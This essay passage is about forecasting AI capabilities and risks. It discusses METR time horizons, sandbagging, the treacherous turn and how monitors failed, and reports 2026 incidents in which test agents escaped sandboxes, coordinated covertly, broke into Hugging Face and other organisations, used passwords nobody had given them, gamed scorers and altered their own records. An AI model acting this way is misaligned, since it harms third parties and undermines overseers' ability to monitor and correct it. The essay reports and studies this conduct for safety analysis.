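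The same forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. But in a randomised laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve how well novices did biology work. OpenAI was judging what a model might enable, whereas the trial measured what novices managed to do in the lab. Someone who predicted novices' practical skill from a model's written answers would have guessed too high. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, though, and it can't show what newer models would do.

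The best-known forecast that turned out too high is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. The group's own review of its early predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, or 75 percent if the individual predictions are averaged instead of the categories. In the scenario, the best model solves 85 percent of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. The predicted effect of AI on the speed of AI research was also too high. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

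Later evidence makes it less clear that the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a report in November 2026 after investigating research at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. He adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

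In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's figure of 1.9 measures the growth of test scores at one company from all causes, not just AI, so the match is partly a coincidence. It is still enough to cast doubt on the claim that the scenario is too fast.

METR's figure includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have thought that progress was steady apart from one jump at Mythos. Outsiders can therefore underestimate the strongest existing AI even if they interpret every published test result correctly.

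Ramez Naam thinks the influential forecasts are still much too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI, and finds that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks. The length of task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted.

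Naam and METR could both be right, because benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer can check. An attempt to break into a server also has a clear result, so test scores may be a fair guide to hacking. They are a weaker guide to whether an AI could keep a network of human helpers loyal for a year. Humans could therefore underestimate an AI's hacking and overestimate its long-term planning. A company that based all its defences on one forecast of "AI progress" would probably get some of them wrong.

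### Tests that the strongest models have outgrown

Forecasts would matter less if humans could measure each new model accurately when it arrived. METR's best-known measurement is a time horizon for software work. It pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, has a model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *k* sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. To find *h*, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, many values of *h* fit the results almost equally well.

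Humans have already underestimated AI. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite take a human 8 hours or more. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might lower the best models' 50 percent time horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent. AISI has the same difficulty measuring hacking ability, since only six of its hacking tasks last 8 hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

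In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how it counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task didn't allow. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

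METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. If a security team used the lowest figure when the highest was closer to the truth, it would underestimate the length of the tasks the model could complete by a factor of more than 20.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but this is slow. In the LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a reply from METR's side describes MirrorCode, a set of long tasks made with Epoch AI. Models seem to have mastered part of it before the two organisations finished it.

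METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

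A time horizon can mislead even when METR measures it well. The usual curve assumes that tasks get harder by the same amount each time their length doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the results for 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so AIs could go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. People who saw AIs quickly reach 30 minutes could have expected too much progress afterwards.

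Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An AI with a software horizon of days might still need people for ordinary physical jobs, and guards who knew only the software figure could overlook this weakness.

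### Could a model hide its strength?

Humans could also underestimate a model because it *sandbags*, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model that can tell when it is being tested has more opportunity to do this.

Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". This method detects awareness only when the model writes it down, so it could miss some. It also works less well if developers train a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, because the model may learn to leave out what they dislike. METR praises OpenAI for avoiding this kind of training.

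A model can reason about a test without sandbagging on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was mostly the opposite of sandbagging, since the model was trying to get a higher score than it had earned. But both make a model's score an unreliable measure of its ability, and a model that can reason about how a test works is better able to do either.

Sandbagging would be especially dangerous because much of the case for releasing today's models depends on what they can't do. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for ability, explaining that lack of ability does more than good goals to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over current models. If a model hid the relevant abilities during such tests, the results would be falsely reassuring.

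Developers can partly protect against this by training a model further on a task that it does badly. If its score jumps after very little training, they can suspect that it had the ability all along. Playing weak is also risky for an AI, because training favours models that score well and a company is likely to replace one that doesn't. An AI could reduce that risk by hiding only a few abilities. Developers should therefore look hardest at dangerous skills that lag behind related ones, as when a model writes excellent software but seems very bad at finding security flaws.

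### What can good behaviour reveal?

Humans who can't fully trust tests of strength may look at behaviour instead. How much they can learn from it depends on how often a misaligned model would behave differently from an aligned one. Let M mean that a model is misaligned, A that it is aligned, and E that people observe some piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model is misaligned once they have seen the evidence:

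P(M | E) = P(M) · P(E | M) / [P(M) · P(E | M) + P(A) · P(E | A)]

Suppose people start with a 10 percent probability that a model is misaligned. They expect 99 percent of aligned models to behave well in a test, and 95 percent of misaligned ones, because most of those would have a reason to. They also expect 30 percent of misaligned models and 1 percent of aligned ones to acquire computing power that nobody can explain.

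| What people observe | Expected from misaligned models | Expected from aligned models | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in the test | 95% | 99% | 9.6% |
| Bad behaviour in the test | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| Unexplained computing power | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| No unexplained computing power | 70% | 99% | 7.3% |

Good behaviour barely changes the probability, but an unexplained acquisition raises it to about 77 percent. Foreknowledge helps people decide which evidence to collect. Without the thesis of instrumental convergence, they might have put all their effort into talking to the model and never checked who was renting servers.

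Passing 50 tests would lower the probability to 1.4 percent if the model's chances of slipping on each test were independent. If the model recognised every test, as the strategic coding assistant did in the earlier example, the probability would stay near 9.6 percent.

The best signs are those a misaligned AI can't easily avoid producing. Suppose a takeover needed so much computing power, and records of its use were so thorough, that 90 percent of misaligned models would show up in them. Finding nothing in the records would then lower the probability of misalignment to 1.1 percent, which is far more reassuring than any single polite conversation. A chokepoint can therefore provide useful evidence even before anyone uses it to stop an AI.

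But people who underestimate the AI will also misread this evidence. Suppose they think their records would expose 90 percent of misaligned models, but the true figure is 30 percent. After a clean inspection, they will put the probability of misalignment at 1.1 percent when it should be 7.3 percent. Acquiring computing power without an explanation is also weaker evidence of misalignment if aligned models often do it. If 10 percent of them did, seeing it would raise the probability of misalignment to only 25 percent. Companies could keep that share of aligned models low by requiring their AIs to log the reason for every purchase.

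### Does suspicion make reassurance impossible?

Some critics think that anyone who believes in the treacherous turn can never accept evidence that an AI is safe. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) compares the belief to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. A standard argument against the existence of God starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying alone in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge, since God may have reasons we can't understand.

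Their critics say that this reply proves too much. If apparently pointless suffering may always serve some greater good, someone who finds an injured child tied to a tree can't know whether helping would be right. Danaher thinks that Bostrom's argument may have a similar problem. People who want to test an AI in a closed environment before they release it reason that if it keeps seeming safe, it probably is. Bostrom answers with the treacherous turn. He adds that a dangerous AI might also hide its intelligence, and Danaher points out that we would then have to wonder whether some existing machine had already done so. His examples from 2015 are Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, the computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

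Danaher sees two opposite conclusions one could draw from this. If such suspicions are absurd, Bostrom should revise the idea of a treacherous turn, and people can continue with careful testing. If they are reasonable, we should be more worried than Bostrom is and shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he thinks the debate needs a standard for how likely a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

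The calculation above partly answers this objection. The 10 percent probability of misalignment before the test is an average of the 9.6 percent that would follow good behaviour and the 36 percent that would follow bad behaviour, weighted by how likely each is. So if bad behaviour would raise the probability, good behaviour must lower it at least slightly. Good behaviour would provide no evidence only if misaligned models behaved well exactly as often as aligned ones. The treacherous turn makes that nearly true of easy tests, but not of every observation.

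Danaher also likens Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. However, an AI, unlike the sun, could have a reason to mislead the people studying it. An auditor who distrusts a company's suspiciously tidy accounts isn't doubting all reasoning from experience, and would usually ask the bank for its own records. Danaher accepts that the doubt applies only to AIs, which could keep up a deception for much longer than a human could.

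The suspicion about Watson seems absurd because nobody had reason to think Watson could make such a plan. It is less absurd for a model that visibly reasons about its evaluation and whose abilities METR can't measure reliably. The argument for dismissing the treacherous turn has therefore become weaker since 2015. That doesn't mean we should worry about a treacherous turn from every AI, because a system with well-understood limits can be safe to use whatever its goals are.

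METR's position may sound like the one Danaher criticises. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was partly reassured, because the faults were fairly easy to see and OpenAI had caught and reported them. It says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, since they may have learned to evade detection. A critic could therefore complain that no result would satisfy METR.

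Finding no faults in a new model can be good news overall and still make the worst case more likely. Suppose people think there is a 60 percent chance that the model is aligned, a 30 percent chance that it has faults it can't hide, and a 10 percent chance that it has faults it hides perfectly. If they then find no faults, the chance that it is aligned rises to 86 percent, and the chance that it is hiding faults rises to 14 percent. METR says that outsiders can't determine which is true with a test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

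In a later version of the objection, the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence. It is fair to ask for such predictions, and the idea of a treacherous turn can provide at least some of them. If the idea is right, models that are good at recognising tests should tend to behave better in them than in real work. Researchers can look for that difference now, and if it doesn't appear as models become more capable, people who believe in the treacherous turn should become less confident.

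Goertzel instead predicts a "sordid stumble", in which AIs with bad values give themselves away through clumsy early lies. GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious attempts at concealment fit his prediction better than Bostrom's. They don't refute Bostrom, because he expects only a sufficiently capable AI to deceive successfully. But such attempts give humans a chance to study concealment while they can still catch it.

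## Have people acted on the AI behaviour they foresaw?

In 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a command line) did several things that researchers had predicted years earlier. They left the closed environments where companies were testing them, used passwords nobody had given them, and tried to cheat on their tests. In some cases, nobody noticed for months.

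### What people had predicted

Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AIs would seek resources, and AI companies later saw small examples of related behaviour. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns its reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI refers to its work from that time in its technical report on the worst of the 2026 incidents, and says that all of today's leading language models engage in reward hacking.

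The companies' safety policies addressed some of the same risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for models that showed even low-level autonomous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, listed "model autonomy" among the risks the company would track. In 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described how, when a hacking exercise failed to start, the model got into the system running it and took the answer from there. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that it had elements of instrumental convergence.

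The last of these warnings came in May 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16 percent of agents' successful runs on tasks that take a human eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 misalignment incidents it analysed involved deception.

AI companies therefore knew the general strategy a determined agent might follow when it couldn't do its task, but not which system it would break into or when.

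### The incidents and who noticed them

On 8 July, OpenAI began a round of tests with tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone on a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and use security flaws. The agents were not allowed to use the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents began leaving messages for one another through a service meant for installing software. Many of them had impossible tasks. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Other agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their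 own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results.

By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems, collected passwords, and downloaded private code. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many ended then.

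Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, agents in another test set off an alarm inside OpenAI, and the investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the files that agents had stored. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

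Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and three models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

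| What happened | When | Who noticed | How long it took | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems during a test | January | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | At least 6 months | Told those affected and searched far more records |
| Three Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Stopped all hacking tests on the day it found the first signs |
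| OpenAI agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | May | An OpenAI team | About two weeks from the first message | The activity continued into June |
| OpenAI agents took control of the service for installing software | 26 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool | 1 day | Let the test continue, then took the service offline on 5 July |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days until Hugging Face announced it, 9 until OpenAI made the connection | Stopped the tests and shut down the models |
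| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | September | OpenAI | Not reported | Paused training of its most capable models |

The table leaves out an incident that AISI reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. There were probably other cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

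### Warnings that people saw but didn't use

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack began, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Within a day, staff correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using a software service to communicate and to reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them.

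A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the route that the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still hadn't realised that agents were communicating, so they had treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from the test environment and cut the environment's outside connections, restricting network access itself rather than blocking a single route as it had in July.

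Both companies had also concentrated their monitoring on areas other than tests. OpenAI reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but said in August that it had focused on internal use of its models and on the main training runs, which it considered the highest risk. In April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, because it expected its own agents and outside attackers to become more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed tests, especially those run by outside partners. Tests of hacking ability now look like an obvious place to guard, because they combine a very capable model, weakened safeguards and a task that rewards breaking into things.

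Anthropic's forecast was accurate enough to justify moving 150 people, but the actual gap remained open. The security team that could watch only one of two routes faced a similar problem.

People also have to find the important warnings among many others. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, automatic filters flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Reviewing these at one minute each would take a person more than 70 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. People can also learn to ignore real warnings after seeing false ones. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as mistakes, which left those tasks in use for longer.

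OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning during tests as well, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity that set off a severe alarm if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule could have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff understood what was happening and let it continue.

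Anthropic later tested its new monitors on the old incidents and found that those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed what Mythos 5 did. The model's persuasive argument that it was in a simulation misled them. A different monitor, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

One of the fastest responses to these incidents came from people who weren't thinking about AI takeover. Automatic security checks at PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, without any forecast of the model's goals. By contrast, the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement hadn't noticed the intrusions.

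### Were the agents following a plan against humans?

No investigation has found that any of these agents was trying to take over or had a goal beyond its test. METR concluded that when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

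Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did try to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. However, they wrote openly about this in their reasoning, which a scheming AI would avoid, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than the automatic scorer. Anthropic found no coordination, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its four cases.

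The incidents support part of the forecast. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, and an email address to open the account. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to buy one. When it couldn't get any, it found a free email provider. As far as anyone knows, nobody had trained it to seek money. It looked for money because money would have helped with a task unrelated to getting rich, as instrumental convergence predicts. But it stopped needing money once it found another method, as Gallow might have expected.

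The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Hägele and colleagues' view that failing AIs cause something like industrial accidents. It did begin with an accident, because OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But the agents then divided up the work and pursued a single aim for days.

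The behaviour had probably been growing during training. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for tampering with the systems around them, and that both became more common over the training runs that led to the model mainly responsible. To test whether such rewards could cause serious misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and interfered with its own reward. Versions without that training didn't misbehave as much. Developers could therefore have used their training records to predict trouble, without any theory about what an AI with strange goals would want.

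Limited access restricts what outsiders can conclude about the agents' motives. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. METR says its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about the text, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since given METR at least eight weeks to study its four incidents.

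First impressions of motive can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had said it thought the internet was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

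These cases therefore test whether humans can detect and stop agents that weren't trying to hide from them. That should be easier than stopping a strategic opponent, so the delays are a bad sign for plans to catch a treacherous turn by watching for it. But the companies had deliberately removed safeguards that their public products have. OpenAI estimates that its standard instructions and software can reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems in these tests more than 100-fold. Releasing the same models with those safeguards would have been much less risky than testing them without them.

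### What the companies did afterwards

Both companies took weeks or months to recognise the problem, but acted quickly once they had. OpenAI began stopping its tests about five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. Anthropic began its search and stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found all three of the first incidents.

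The companies then slowed some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also kept a significant number of training runs and tests of its next model, Astra, on hold until they met stricter security rules, because it had decided that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. According to Nolan (2026), it was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Anthropic used the time to build a monitor that blocks escape attempts, and kept some training tasks on hold until people could check them.

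In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Before restarting on 1 October, the company barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out, which revealed flaws nobody had known about.

There is some evidence that newer models behave better. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took comparable actions about 30 percent of the time. The reconstruction was a simulation, however, and the newer models misbehaved only after saying so. They might be more careful in real life, but a security team could hardly rely on a model that attacks outsiders in about 30 percent of tests.

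Each company also decided for itself when to end its pause. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its public safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked this.

### Why promises made in advance weaken

A company could avoid having to decide under pressure by promising in advance to stop when certain things happen. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

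A simple game shows why competition has this effect. Suppose that each of two companies, A and B, adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster if it continues its work, and that a disaster would reduce each company's payoff by 100. Pausing reduces a company's payoff by 1 because it loses time. If only one company pauses, the other also takes customers worth 2 from it. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff.

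| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −1, −1 | −4, 1 |
| A continues | 1, −4 | −2, −2 |

Both companies would be better off if both paused than if both continued. But each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If A has promised to pause, it will want to break the promise when the time comes to keep it, just as Conitzer's leader wants to back out of an announced audit. Nobody outside A can stop it from doing so, because A wrote the promise and can rewrite it.

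One defence of Anthropic's change is that a careful company shouldn't leave AI development to careless ones. That may be right, but any company could use the same argument, including one that wrongly thinks it is the careful one. A pledge that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead also doesn't bind it in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

The game also suggests why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in the summer without any agreement. In this example, a company does better by pausing alone if its own work adds more than three percentage points to the risk. An attack by a company's own agents can raise its estimate of that added risk above three points. The summer pauses also cost much less than stopping development would, because they were short and covered only part of the companies' work. But the estimate may fall again as the memory of the attack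 fades, while the customers are still worth as much as before.

Agreement between companies changes the choice. If each will pause only when the other does, and each can check, they are choosing between −1 and −2, and both will pause. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter took this approach, calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. The company distinguishes between slowing down by itself and slowing the whole field, which it thinks needs a lawful mechanism that others can verify. The incidents show why verification is difficult. For months, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't know everything their own agents were doing, so an inspector would have had to find things that the companies had missed.

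### What kind of warning would move governments?

The American government responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, the president and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to accept outside audits and oversight by their boards. The president called this "self-policing". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

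The government also set up a task force to coordinate its policy. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February 2027. On 3 December, its members met the companies to set deadlines. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is roughly what happened in July.

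The warning therefore affected what the government asked for, but the accord gives the government no way to penalise a company that misses a date. Even if every company keeps to the timetable, the minimum standards will arrive more than six months after the attack on Hugging Face.

One of the people who investigated that attack thinks it should have counted for more, calling it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and adding that it "might be the last one we get". A good argument for the second claim is that the agents were easy to study because they wrote down what they were doing, whereas a more capable system that had learned to hide its reasoning might leave no such record. The opposite view is that much more will go wrong before anything irreversible does, and the number of incidents in 2026 is some evidence for it. Both views could be right if future failures are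 numerous but harder to interpret.

A government could also accept every fact about the attack and see no reason to change the law. Nobody died, OpenAI's customers lost no data, and people could easily put the attack down to a company setting up a test badly. Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to draw this kind of alternative lesson from a warning. They also predicted another lesson that OpenAI draws in its report, that AI should be used more widely in defence. That is sensible advice for a company worried about hackers, but it gives governments a reason to want more capable models sooner. OpenAI does also conclude that its alignment training had failed, and CyberScoop emphasises that OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security.

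Deaths might persuade governments to act where a computer break-in did not. In 1937, an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Reformers had been trying to pass a stronger drug law since 1933, so much of the work was already done when public opinion changed. People who expect an AI disaster could prepare similarly by drafting rules and agreeing on what evidence would trigger them. Untested medicines didn't become harder to regulate while Congress waited, but if a government waits for an AI to kill people, the next system may be much harder to stop.
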